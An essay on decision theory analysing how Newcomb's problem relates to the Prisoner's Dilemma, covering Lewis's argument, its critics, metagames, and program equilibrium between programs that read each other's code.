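Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because the story can be read as either of two games. They describe each game with a Bayes net, a diagram showing which variables' probabilities depend on which other variables. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist.

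In Fearful's game, the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the chooser then sets the probability of each choice. If the predictor is accurate enough, the chooser should take one box. In Realist's game, the predictor fixes the overall probability of each forecast, and the chooser picks independently of the forecast, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor does. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games can't both describe the situation. For example, if a chooser takes both boxes three times in four, independently of the forecast, the forecast can't always be right.

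Taking one box is justified only if the sum of the accuracies a and b reaches 1.001. In Realist's game, the prediction is independent of the choice, so the sum is always 1. For example, a predictor that forecasts one box 60% of the time is right about 60% of one-boxers and 40% of two-boxers, so a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. In Fearful's game, the sum can be almost 2.

Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's perfect accuracy a "red herring", and they are right that the two games conflict at almost any level of accuracy. But accuracy still affects what Fearful should do, since one-boxing stops being worthwhile if accuracy falls below 0.5005.

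*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), a fuller version of the same paper, adds that both players' utility functions are irrelevant. The predictor's utility function is irrelevant only if the story has already fixed how the predictor responds to its forecast. The paper mentions that some writers give the predictor the negative of the chooser's utility, which makes it the money-saving predictor from the table of motives. If this predictor could choose its response, it would always leave the box empty, and then even Fearful should take both boxes.

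Realist misdescribes many two-boxers, however. They accept that the choice and the forecast are correlated, perhaps because both depend on the chooser's character, but deny that the choice affects the forecast. Representing this view requires a third variable, character, with arrows to both the choice and the forecast. Causal decision theory then cuts the arrow from character to choice and leaves the forecast unchanged, so it recommends taking both boxes even if the predictor is very accurate. Wolpert and Benford's nets have only two variables, so they can't represent this view. Their argument shows that two ways of describing the problem are incompatible, but not that this incompatibility explains the philosophers' dispute.

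They also say that the paradox would be the same if the algorithm made its "prediction" after the choice. A causal reasoner would disagree. If the predictor filled the box in response to the choice, a causal reasoner would take one box, because doing so would cause the million to be there.

### When an extra option hurts

The economist John Geanakoplos treats Newcomb's problem as one about having too many options. His paper *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (1996) uses games in which payoffs can depend on what players believe as well as on what they do. We then don't have to invent payoffs for the predictor, because its belief about the chooser can directly determine the chooser's winnings.

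Suppose the chooser can take only the opaque box. The predictor expects this, and the chooser gets $1,000,000. Now add the option of taking both boxes. Whatever the predictor believes, taking both pays $1,000 more, so it is dominant. But a predictor who expects the chooser to take both leaves the opaque box empty, so the chooser gets only $1,000, which is $999,000 less than before the option was added.

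In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player is harmed by the other's option to confess rather than by their own. If Tanya and Cinque could only stay silent, each would get 2. If Tanya alone could also confess, she would do so and get 3, while Cinque would get 0. Having that option would hurt her only if Cinque could respond to it, and he can't. When both can confess, both end up worse off than if neither could.

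So Geanakoplos's comparison identifies a real difference between the two games. It doesn't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem, because it assumes that a chooser with a dominant option will take it. A one-boxer rejects that assumption, and would say the extra option does no harm if a good predictor can foresee that the chooser won't use it.

### Whether the other player has a reason to cheat

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, accepted one-boxing but was not ready to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009), he was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky had imagined playing against an AI system that cares only about making paperclips. He said he would cooperate if he expected the system's choice to match his, and defect otherwise.

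Dai objected that the paperclip maker would like to make Yudkowsky believe this about it and then defect. Yudkowsky would have to use resources to check, and if checking took more than he stood to gain from cooperation, cooperation would be impossible. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, each player gains only 1 from mutual cooperation. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser is similarly tempted to look like a one-boxer and then take both boxes, but we can stipulate that the predictor sees through any deception. Dai pointed out that the standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma instead assumes that players can't convince each other of such things without using too many resources.

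Dai also reported Tim Freeman's suggestion for how one AI system could prove to another what code it runs. Both systems would supervise the construction of a replacement that runs the code, and the first system would then shut down and give the replacement its resources. Dai thought this would use so many resources that even superintelligent systems might have to defect unless the stakes were high.

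A reader called saturn proposed using an opponent's record instead. In saturn's example, 87% of the opponent's past games ended in mutual defection, 12% in mutual cooperation and 1% in unequal outcomes. If the opponent was the one who defected in half of the unequal games, it cooperated with 96% of cooperators and defected against more than 99% of defectors. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, a player who trusted this record would expect 1.92 from cooperating and about 1.01 from defecting. Dai replied that the record doesn't show why the opponent cooperated. The opponent may match other players' choices on principle, or may only want people to think so. These two kinds of opponent would play differently in a game whose result stayed secret.

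In a later discussion, Yudkowsky agreed that the incentives in the two problems differ. He suggested that spending effort looking for a way to defect could itself count as defection, or as defection with some probability. This would close a loophole for a player who plans to cooperate unless a safe way to cheat turns up. But the other player would have to detect the search, which may be harder than checking a finished plan, so Dai's problem of the effort required remains.

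The difference would remain even if checking were free and perfect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by defecting, whereas a predictor that only wants to be right gains nothing by leaving the box empty for a one-boxer.

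## Judging whether a dilemma between players who choose alike is still a Prisoner's Dilemma

Lewis argues that a prisoner faces the same decision as the chooser in Newcomb's problem, even though a fellow prisoner and the predictor want different things. He considers the decision from one player's side, where the motives of whoever controls the million matter only as evidence about whether the player will get it.

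### From a predictor to a fellow prisoner

Lewis retells the story of the prisoners with boxes of money. Tanya and Cinque sit in separate rooms, each with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Each may take the thousand or leave it. If Cinque leaves his, Tanya receives a million dollars in an opaque box, and if Tanya leaves hers, Cinque receives a million. (Lewis calls taking the thousand "ratting", because he considers it rational.) Tanya's winnings are the same four amounts as in Newcomb's problem:

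| | Cinque leaves his thousand | Cinque takes his thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya leaves hers** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Tanya takes hers** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Lewis describes her position with three conditions:

1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if Cinque leaves his thousand.

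Newcomb's chooser is in the same position, except that she gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference by dropping the details he thinks inessential, one at a time.

He first argues that a prediction doesn't have to come before the event, since scientists credit a new theory with "predicting" facts they already knew. The choice must have no effect on the prediction, and predicting in advance is only one way to ensure that. No one even has to make a prediction. A computer could run some procedure and send a pulse of current to a machine that delivers the money, as long as the procedure's result could have justified a prediction of Tanya's choice.

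One such procedure is to simulate Tanya by building a replica of her, putting it in a replica of her situation and seeing whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be anything from an atom-for-atom duplicate to a pattern of beads on an abacus, and its reliability could vary. The easiest replica of a person to find is another person in the same position, such as Cinque. If he serves as the replica, Tanya gets the million if and only if he leaves his thousand, which is also the condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cinque's position mirrors hers, so Lewis concludes that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

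The step from a purpose-built replica to Cinque needs the most scrutiny, because it replaces something designed to track Tanya's choice with a man who happens to be in the same predicament. The million now depends on his choice, which may reveal very little about hers. Lewis admits this, but argues that even a poor replica is good enough.

### Why an average is enough

By the evidential rule, Tanya should leave her thousand even if Cinque is a poor replica of her, because a million is so much more than a thousand. Let a be her probability that he leaves his thousand if she leaves hers, and b her probability that he takes his if she takes hers. She should leave the thousand if a + b is more than 1.001, as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis states this condition as an average, requiring the mean of a and b to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.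 This threshold is 0.5005 if value is proportional to money, and somewhat higher if the million is worth less than a thousand times as much to her as the thousand.

The average of a and b is enough because taking the thousand gains Tanya $1,000 whether or not Cinque takes his. She gets another $1,000,000 if Cinque leaves his, whatever she does. By leaving the thousand, she gives up $1,000 and raises her estimate of the chance of the million from 1 − b to a. That is a rise of a + b − 1, so values of 0.9 and 0.2 are as good as 0.55 and 0.55.

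The same holds in Soares and Fallenstein's table, where defecting gains 1 in either column and the required average is 0.75. But it doesn't hold in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Take the earlier game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, where the gains from defecting are 7 and 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.7, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 3.7. If a is 0.7 and b is 1, cooperating is worth 2.1 and defecting only 1. The average is 0.85 both times, yet the better choice is different. In general, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if

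a(R − S) + b(T − P) > T − S,

and a and b have equal weight only if the two gains from defecting are equal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any ordinary two-player Prisoner's Dilemma can take the form of Lewis's table. That is true of the order of the payoffs but not of their sizes. A game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0 would need a transparent box that holds 7 if the other player cooperates and 1 if he defects. Dominance and expected payoff can still conflict in such a game, so Lewis's main idea holds, but his simple test of reliability no longer works.

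### Whether every Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies

Howard Sobel objected in 1985 that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. Badici (2023) sets out this objection in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* to answer it. Sobel considers players who are nearly certain to make the same choice and points out that the reason for their certainty matters.

Suppose Tanya, with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, is 99% sure that she will confess and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that Cinque will. She is then 98% sure that they will choose alike. But her choice is no evidence of his, so even if she stayed silent, she would give him only a 1% chance of doing the same. Her expected payoff is 0.02 from silence and 1.02 from confessing. Confessing is better by both the evidential and causal rules, so she doesn't have Newcomb's problem. Psychological twins do have it, because each twin's choice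 is good evidence of the other's, whichever choice it is.

Badici accepts examples like this but denies that they count against Lewis. He thinks Cinque is a good replica of Tanya if he reasons as she does, and that it is not enough that their choices will probably match. Lewis says in a note that even if the players are too unlike each other for the two rules to conflict, one could still legitimately call their situation a version of Newcomb's problem, since it meets the conditions.

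This defence makes the thesis harder to refute but less interesting. Lewis opens by claiming that the two problems are one when "considered as puzzles about rationality", and there is no puzzle where both rules give the same advice. Sobel is right if such cases don't count as Newcomb problems. If they do, every Prisoner's Dilemma may well be a Newcomb problem, but saying so tells us little about dilemmas between strangers.

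Sobel's distinction also exposes a weakness in a popular argument for cooperating. According to the argument, two rational players in the same position will choose alike, and they do better if both cooperate, so cooperating is rational. But if rationality requires defecting, two rational players will choose alike by both defecting. A player who cooperates then shows only that she isn't rational, which is no reason to expect a rational partner to cooperate. Lewis remarks that partners may also be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality. That likeness would support the argument better, because it extends to their mistakes.

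Badici also relies on shared rationality. He thinks that players who know they are both rational and in symmetrical positions know enough to treat each other's choices as predictive. They probably need some further likeness. A slight one would be enough with a million and a thousand at stake, but not with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs. If 60% of silent players have silent partners and 60% of confessors have confessing partners, silence is worth 1.2 on average and confession 1.8.

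So it is an open question how often the two rules conflict in real dilemmas. Lewis thought that Prisoner's Dilemmas were "deplorably common" and that Newcomb's problem therefore arises in real life. His argument supports that conclusion only where people are alike enough, given what they stand to gain.

Woodward (2006) raises a different doubt about everyday cases in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Countries setting trade barriers and firms setting prices usually face each other repeatedly. Woodward argues that in a repeated Newcomb problem, a chooser does better by leaving the thousand every time, even if the predictor is only a little better than chance. Taking the dominant option is therefore bad advice for everyday dilemmas.

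Repetition changes the payoffs, as in the earlier example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that becomes a Stag Hunt. But Lewis's thesis is about a single round, and repetition gives a causal reasoner a new reason to cooperate only if the other party responds to past choices. If the predictor ignores past choices, taking the thousand still makes the player $1,000 richer in every round.

### Whether near-certain matching removes two outcomes

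In 2013, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez went further and argued that whatever turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Newcomb problem also stops it from being a Prisoner's Dilemma. Newcomb's chooser knows that the million depends on a prediction of her own choice. Tanya can know the same only if she is highly confident that Cinque is similar enough to simulate her. But then she must regard the two outcomes in which they choose differently as "to all intents and purposes impossible". A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma takes all four outcomes seriously, so Tanya can't believe that she is in one.

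Badici replies that Tanya doesn't need high confidence. Lewis requires only that the million depend on some process whose result could justify a prediction of her choice. Cinque's choice is such a process, even if the prediction it justifies is a poor one.

The numbers support Badici. In Lewis's story, the two rules begin to conflict when the players still choose differently almost half the time. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, they conflict at 80% matching, when one game in five ends in a mismatch. Badici also gives a version of Newcomb's problem that is less favourable to his case, with $1,100 in the opaque box and $1,000 in the transparent one. The rules then conflict only above about 95.45% reliability, when fewer than one game in 22 ends in a mismatch, but people insure themselves against much smaller risks than that.

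Badici calls the other half of the objection, that near-certain matching would spoil a Prisoner's Dilemma, questionable, but he does not pursue it. There is good reason to reject it. In the standard analysis, both players are rational and know this about each other, so they can be certain that both will defect and that neither mutual cooperation nor the unequal outcomes will happen. If a Prisoner's Dilemma needed four outcomes that the players thought might happen, two players who knew each other to be rational could never be in one. Yet such players are the textbook case, and the complaint about their result is that they miss mutual cooperation, even though everyone knew they would.

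The objection would also apply to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is nearly perfect, the chooser can practically rule out getting $1,001,000 or nothing. Philosophers still keep those two outcomes in the payoff table because the argument for taking both boxes depends on them. Bermúdez therefore needs a further reason to remove two outcomes from the prisoners' table but not from Newcomb's.

### Choosing against a player or against a fixed background

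In 2015, Bermúdez distinguished parametric from strategic choices. In a parametric choice, one agent chooses and the environment fixes everything else. In a strategic choice, what is rational for each agent depends partly on what the others choose. He classes the Prisoner's Dilemma as strategic and Newcomb's problem as parametric, because the predictor practically knows what the chooser will do, doesn't really make a choice of its own, and has no preferences among the outcomes. On this view, anyone who treats Cinque as a replica is treating a player as part of the environment.

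Badici disputes all three points, arguing that even a very reliable predictor doesn't know the choice unless the prediction is true, which the rules of the game can't guarantee. The predictor could have done otherwise, and the chooser's act doesn't cause the prediction. The predictor also has preferences, since anyone who plays at predicting would rather be right than wrong. Woodward infers from the predictor's behaviour that it wants the chooser to get something but not everything. This gives the same ranking, because the chooser gets nothing or everything only when the prediction is wrong.

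These replies make Newcomb's problem a game, but not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cinque has a reason to defect against a cooperator, while a predictor that wants to be right has none. Two Newcomb problems with such predictors therefore do not make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lewis's conditions describe what Tanya can do, what she can affect and when she gets the million, but not what Cinque wants. Tanya can therefore face the same decision as Newcomb's chooser even though they are playing different games. Anyone trying to work out what Cinque will do needs to know his payoffs, unless they already have figures for a and b.

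### What identical agents should do

Soares and Fallenstein consider the extreme case, in which two identical deterministic agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability p to the other agent cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the causal reasoner and its copy both defect, and each gets 1.

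Soares and Fallenstein think the agents should cooperate, because their moves have to match and 2 each is better than 1 each. The argument doesn't require one agent's move to cause the other's. They object that causal decision theory varies one move and holds the other constant, even though the same program produces both.

Lewis takes the opposite view. He would take the thousand even if the two prisoners were exactly alike and certain to decide alike, because his partner's choice would have been the same whatever he did. Soares and Fallenstein count Gibbard, Harper and Joyce among the theorists who agree with him, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit among those who favour cooperation. Experiments with real twins don't help settle this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, twins cooperate more often than strangers do, but nothing suggests that the argument for cooperation is the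 reason.

The disagreement doesn't require the agents to be perfect copies. Soares and Fallenstein would also cooperate with an opponent who makes the same choice 90% of the time. By the evidential rule, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal reasoner still expects to gain 1 by defecting.

They also imagine an AI system in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. But as with any predictor in a Prisoner's Dilemma, this accuracy gives the system a reason to cooperate only if the programmers tend to make the same choice they predict the system will make.

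Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify who is choosing and when. Suppose an engineer can alter one of two identical agents after the copying but before the game. Soares and Fallenstein agree with causal theorists that the engineer should make that agent defect, since the change won't affect what the other copy does. If the engineer is instead writing the program that both agents will run, the program should cooperate. Causal theorists can accept this too, because writing the program affects both moves. The remaining dispute is about how an agent should reason when it is already running and nobody can alter either copy.

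Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes a similar distinction for Newcomb's problem. He asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a population, perhaps through education. Suppose the predictor is accurate enough that evidential reasoners take one box, while causal reasoners take both. Instilling the causal theory gains each chooser $1,000 but may make the predictor more likely to predict that people will take both boxes. The causal theory pays better on average only if that probability rises by less than 0.001.

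The calculation also applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, though Sjölander doesn't discuss that game. In Soares and Fallenstein's table, defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff and the other's cooperation adds 2. Making an agent defect therefore raises its expected payoff if it lowers the chance of the other's cooperation by less than one half. An engineer who alters one finished copy doesn't lower that chance, but one who changes the shared program from cooperating to defecting lowers it from 1 to 0. Lewis could accept all of this and still defect, because the calculation measures the effects of giving an agent a theory, and he was asking what an agent should do once it faces the choice.

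### Binmore and the charge of analysing the wrong game

According to Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), game theorists widely dismiss the argument from identical players, or reasoning by symmetry, as a mistake, and the economist Ken Binmore calls it magical thinking. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), Binmore describes past proofs that it is rational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma as "fallacious", and attributes the effort spent on them to our wish to believe that people are nice. Tanya would be guilty of magical thinking if she believed that her silence would make Cinque silent, but neither an evidential reasoner nor Soares and Fallenstein need to believe that.

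Binmore's more substantial charge is that anyone who finds cooperation rational in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has changed the game. Lehtinen (2011) examines his reasons in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*. Binmore treats payoffs as a record of choices. We give one prisoner, Tanya, a higher payoff for confessing when the other, Cinque, stays silent because she would confess if she knew Cinque was silent. We do the same for the case where Cinque confesses, because she would confess if she knew that too. If she would confess in both cases, consistency requires her to confess when she doesn't know what Cinque chose. So if she stays silent, Binmore concludes that she was not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

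On this view, a theorist who concludes that identical twins should cooperate is mistakenly analysing a different game from the one the prisoners are playing. In that game, a single decision might settle both moves and the only possible payoffs might be 2 and 1, so staying silent would obviously be right.

However, a twin who follows the evidential rule gives the same answers that Binmore uses to fill in the table. She would confess if she learned that Cinque had stayed silent, and also if she learned that he had confessed. She stays silent only because she doesn't know what he chose, so her own choice is still evidence about his. By Binmore's method, her payoffs have the order T > R > P > S. He can call her inconsistent, but her answers give him no reason to replace the table.

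Lehtinen thinks that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma should defect, but he argues that Binmore changes the game too. Tanya doesn't know what Cinque has chosen, so asking what she would do if she knew changes the game. And if theorists may consider choices that she doesn't face, they could just as well ask her to choose between "both silent" and "both confess", and she would pick "both silent". Lehtinen presents this as absurd, to show that neither kind of hypothetical choice should decide how people play.

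Yet Soares and Fallenstein believe identical agents do choose between "both silent" and "both confess." Each side replaces the original question with an easier one. Binmore asks about a game where the other player's move is fixed, while Soares and Fallenstein treat the match between the two players' moves as fixed.

Lehtinen's own argument for defecting, like the causal calculation for identical agents, uses the same probability that the other player will cooperate, whichever choice a player makes. It therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks this probability depends on the player's choice.

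But he is right that players can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without contradiction. They would be breaking a rule of rational choice that he considers very compelling. If cooperating always meant that the players had been in some other game, the advice to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would be useless, because everyone in one would defect by definition.

### When the unequal outcomes cannot occur

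If two players are bound to choose alike, it is hard to see why the payoffs for choosing differently should matter. In the following games, mutual cooperation always pays 2 and mutual defection always pays 1. Only T and S change:

| T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Chicken |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Hero |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

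A player who is certain of a match and compares only the matched outcomes gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting in every row. This player would cooperate in all 12 symmetric games named earlier, since R is greater than P in each.

Hero is an anti-coordination game, meaning that each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Newcomb's problem is similar in that the chooser would like to take both boxes after the predictor has forecast one, and so wants the choice and the forecast to differ. If they can't differ, this preference has no effect on the decision, and the recommendation is the same whether we call the problem a Prisoner's Dilemma or an anti-coordination game.

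This works only if the probability of a mismatch is exactly zero. If T in the first row's Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 3 to 13, then at 90% matching, cooperating is still worth 1.8, but defecting is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 13 = 2.2. The evidential recommendation therefore switches from cooperating to defecting.

It also works only for someone who accepts the evidential comparison. A causal reasoner defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy. In Hero, the same reasoner has no settled answer. If she expects to cooperate, she expects her copy to cooperate too, so defecting looks better. If she expects to defect, cooperating looks better. The payoffs in the unequal outcomes make these very different games to a causal reasoner.

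Saying that those outcomes "cannot occur" could mean that they are unavailable. If the jailer photocopies Tanya's note and files the copy as Cinque's, her note decides both moves, so she can't be the only one to confess. Even a causal reasoner would stay silent, because silence brings about a payoff of 2 and confession a payoff of 1. This is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has one chooser and two outcomes, and T and S don't belong in the table.

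Or it could mean only that they are certain not to happen. Suppose Tanya and Cinque write their own notes but think so much alike that the notes are sure to agree, and both stay silent. Tanya was certain not to go free by confessing alone, but she could have done so. Cinque's note did not depend on hers, so if she had written "I confess", the prosecutor would have released her. The players make two separate choices and each pair of notes has its usual payoffs, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

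Identical deterministic agents are harder to classify. Nobody copies one agent's move and files it for the other, so they are like the prisoners who write their own notes. But one program can't give two different outputs for the same input, so a mismatch is logically impossible, not just very unlikely. Soares and Fallenstein rely on this when they leave out the unequal outcomes.

But logical impossibility rules out too much. A deterministic program has only one output in a given situation. If that output is "defect", then mutual cooperation is logically impossible too, and the agent has nothing left to compare. Soares and Fallenstein raise this difficulty near the start of their paper, when they ask what such a procedure "could have" done. To weigh its options, the agent has to suppose that it does something it may not in fact do, and work out what else would change. All four outcomes are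 available if it supposes that only its own move changes, but only the matched outcomes are available if it supposes that the program's output changes wherever the program runs. Soares and Fallenstein prefer the second way of supposing, but they say that a satisfactory theory of such suppositions doesn't exist yet.

We can classify the game before settling on a theory of how the agents should choose. If each agent makes its own move, and the payoffs for the four pairs of moves satisfy T > R > P > S, then "a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents" is an accurate description. It doesn't follow that the agents should defect, because that conclusion needs the dominance argument. Lewis and his opponents disagree about whether the argument holds for players whose choices are sure to match.

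## Checking whether players choose single moves or policies

The argument for defecting compares a player's two moves while holding the other player's move fixed. But a predictor can choose a policy, which is a rule set in advance for how it will respond to each forecast. With two possible forecasts and two possible responses, there are four policies: always cooperate, match the forecast move, do the opposite, and always defect. The usual two-by-two table leaves out matching and doing the opposite.

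In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study games between computer programs that can read each other's code. They call the original payoff table the base game and the larger game a meta-game. This distinction is useful for any story with a predictor, because the base game can be a Prisoner's Dilemma even if the game in which players choose policies is not.

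### The policy table for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the predictor is always right and the base game is Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma. The predictee's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Always cooperate | Match | Do the opposite | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictee: C** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Predictee: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The predictee no longer has a dominant choice. Defecting is better against three of the policies, but cooperating is better against a matcher, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1. The game over policies is therefore not a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though all its payoffs come from one.

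The result is still mutual defection. "Always defect" never gives the predictor less than another policy, and it gives more than matching if the predictee cooperates. A predictee who expects the predictor to defect whatever it foresees should also defect. Randomising doesn't help, because if the predictee sometimes cooperates, the predictor's best policies are the two that defect against a cooperator, and the predictee does better by defecting against either of them.

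The game theorist Nigel Howard called this kind of table a first-level metagame, the game that would exist if one player chose knowing the other's choice. Marinoff works through an example with different numbers in *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and also reaches mutual defection.

### The policy table for the number game

In the two-by-two number game, the best policy for B, the predictor, is to do the opposite:

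| | Always cooperate | Match | Do the opposite | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: C (writes 1)** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **A: D (writes 2)** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B does the opposite of A, B gets $2 when A cooperates and $1 when A defects, and no other policy gives B more in either case. A's best reply is to defect, so A gets $2 and B gets $1, as before.

The table also has another equilibrium, in which A cooperates and B always defects. If A expects B to write 2 regardless, A should write 1, and B then gets $2. But this equilibrium requires that B would write 2 even after foreseeing that A will write 2, which would cost B a dollar. A predictor that plays its best reply to each forecast would never do that.

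The full number game works the same way. Suppose the agent's policy is to write 10 if it foresees that the human will ask for more than $5, and otherwise to take whatever the human leaves. A human who knows this should write 5, and they split the money evenly. So the agent's weak position comes from treating each forecast as settled and choosing the best reply to it. An agent that could commit to a policy, and make the human aware of it before the human chooses, could do much better.

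### Making a predictor match

A predictor with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs gains by defecting against a cooperator, so it will keep to a policy of matching only if something binds it. A promise might bind it. In *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019) consider a leader who announces how it will respond, then lets the follower move first. The leader will always defect against a defector and has a fixed probability of cooperating with a cooperator. If that probability is 60% in Soares and Fallenstein's table, the follower expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The leader then expects 2.4, more than the 2 it would get by matching every time.

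Babajanyan and colleagues suggest that the leader will keep the promise if it would lose enough prestige by breaking it. The leader would get 3 by always defecting against a cooperator, so breaking the promise gains it 0.6 on average. A leader who had promised to match every time would gain 1. They conclude that the unequal arrangement is more stable than the equal one. But if the leader can change its mind after drawing lots, it gains the full 1 by defecting when it is supposed to cooperate, so the loss of prestige has to be greater than 1.

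Babajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that adding a loss of prestige to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma simply changes the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

### When the players respond to each other's policies

Nigel Howard's second-level metagame makes matching stable without changing any payoffs. The predictor still has its four policies, but the predictee can now choose a different move against each of them. That gives the predictee 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies of its own. One of these is to cooperate only with a matcher:

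| Predictor's policy | Predictee's move | Predictee gets | Predictor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | D | 3 | 0 |
| Match | C | 2 | 2 |
| Do the opposite | D | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | D | 1 | 1 |

The predictee can't do better in any row by changing its move. Marinoff calls this property "set-theoretic dominance" and says that the policy isn't even weakly dominant. The policy is weakly dominant by the usual definition, because each of the other 15 policies does worse than it against at least one of the predictor's policies and better against none.

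The predictor gets the highest payoff by matching, so both players cooperate. "Always defect" no longer exploits the predictee, because the predictee responds to it by defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because the predictor can't get more than 1 if the predictee defects against all four policies. There are three equilibria in which neither player randomises, and both players cooperate in two of them.

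The metagame adds the assumption that the predictee knows the predictor's policy and the predictor knows how the predictee would respond to each policy. The story of Tanya and Cinque doesn't give them this knowledge. Marinoff makes the related objection that if the metagame convinces one prisoner to cooperate, it may equally well convince the other to take advantage by defecting.

In 1975, Brams tried to reach the metagame's cooperative result through prediction, using a leader and a follower who can predict each other. For example, suppose the follower foresees the leader's move perfectly and chooses between matching it and always defecting. The leader cooperates only if it forecasts that the follower will match, and its forecast is right with probability q. The follower then expects 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from matching and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from always defecting, so matching is better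 if q is above 2/3.

So if the leader can predict the follower's policy, the follower has a reason to match, and the follower's matching gives the leader a reason to cooperate. But if the leader has already made the forecast, this calculation will persuade only a follower who accepts the evidential rule. Marinoff adds that two prisoners who meet once have no record they can use to estimate how well they predict each other. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport raised the same difficulty in a reply to Brams.

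### Programs that read each other

If the players are computer programs, one can read the other's policy directly. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) imagines a tournament of one-shot games in which each program receives its opponent's code before it moves. (This is not the Howard who wrote about metagames.) An obvious entry would simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

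Howard's alternative was a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If five copies of it and five programs that always defect each play all the others once, each copy scores 13 and each defector scores 9. The program can compare an opponent with its own complete text, even though it might seem unable to contain that text. It is written as some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks, and it checks whether its opponent consists of those two parts.

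Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, turned the idea into a general theory. Each player submits a program, and a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same as Howard's, cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If only one does, that program defects, and the other player gets at most 1.

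The dominance argument still applies to the moves, since a player who could change only the move would gain by defecting. But here a player can change the move only by changing the program, and the other program responds to the change. The model also assumes that the programs can read each other before they move and that neither player can replace a program afterwards.

Program equilibrium permits outcomes other than cooperation, including one in which both programs always defect. Tennenholtz proves that suitable programs can sustain any pair of strategies, including randomised ones, that gives each player at least the payoff the other can't stop them from getting. That payoff is 1 in Soares and Fallenstein's table, so the leader's unequal arrangement, with expected payoffs of 2.4 and 1.2, is also a program equilibrium. Cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but the theory doesn't establish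 that players will reach it.

J. V. Howard also described a program that works like a matching predictor. Running on a fast computer, it calculates what a slower opponent will do and makes the same move. He pointed out that the slower program then faces Newcomb's problem and does best to cooperate. If the slower program also has the faster one's code, it can check that its opponent is a matcher. An owner who rewrote the fast program to defect would then lose the slow program's cooperation. Matching is stable in the second-level metagame for the same reason.

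### Recognising more than exact copies

A program that cooperates only with exact copies will defect against a copy with one extra space. One remedy is to look for a proof of how the opponent will behave. Duclaux and colleagues discuss DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

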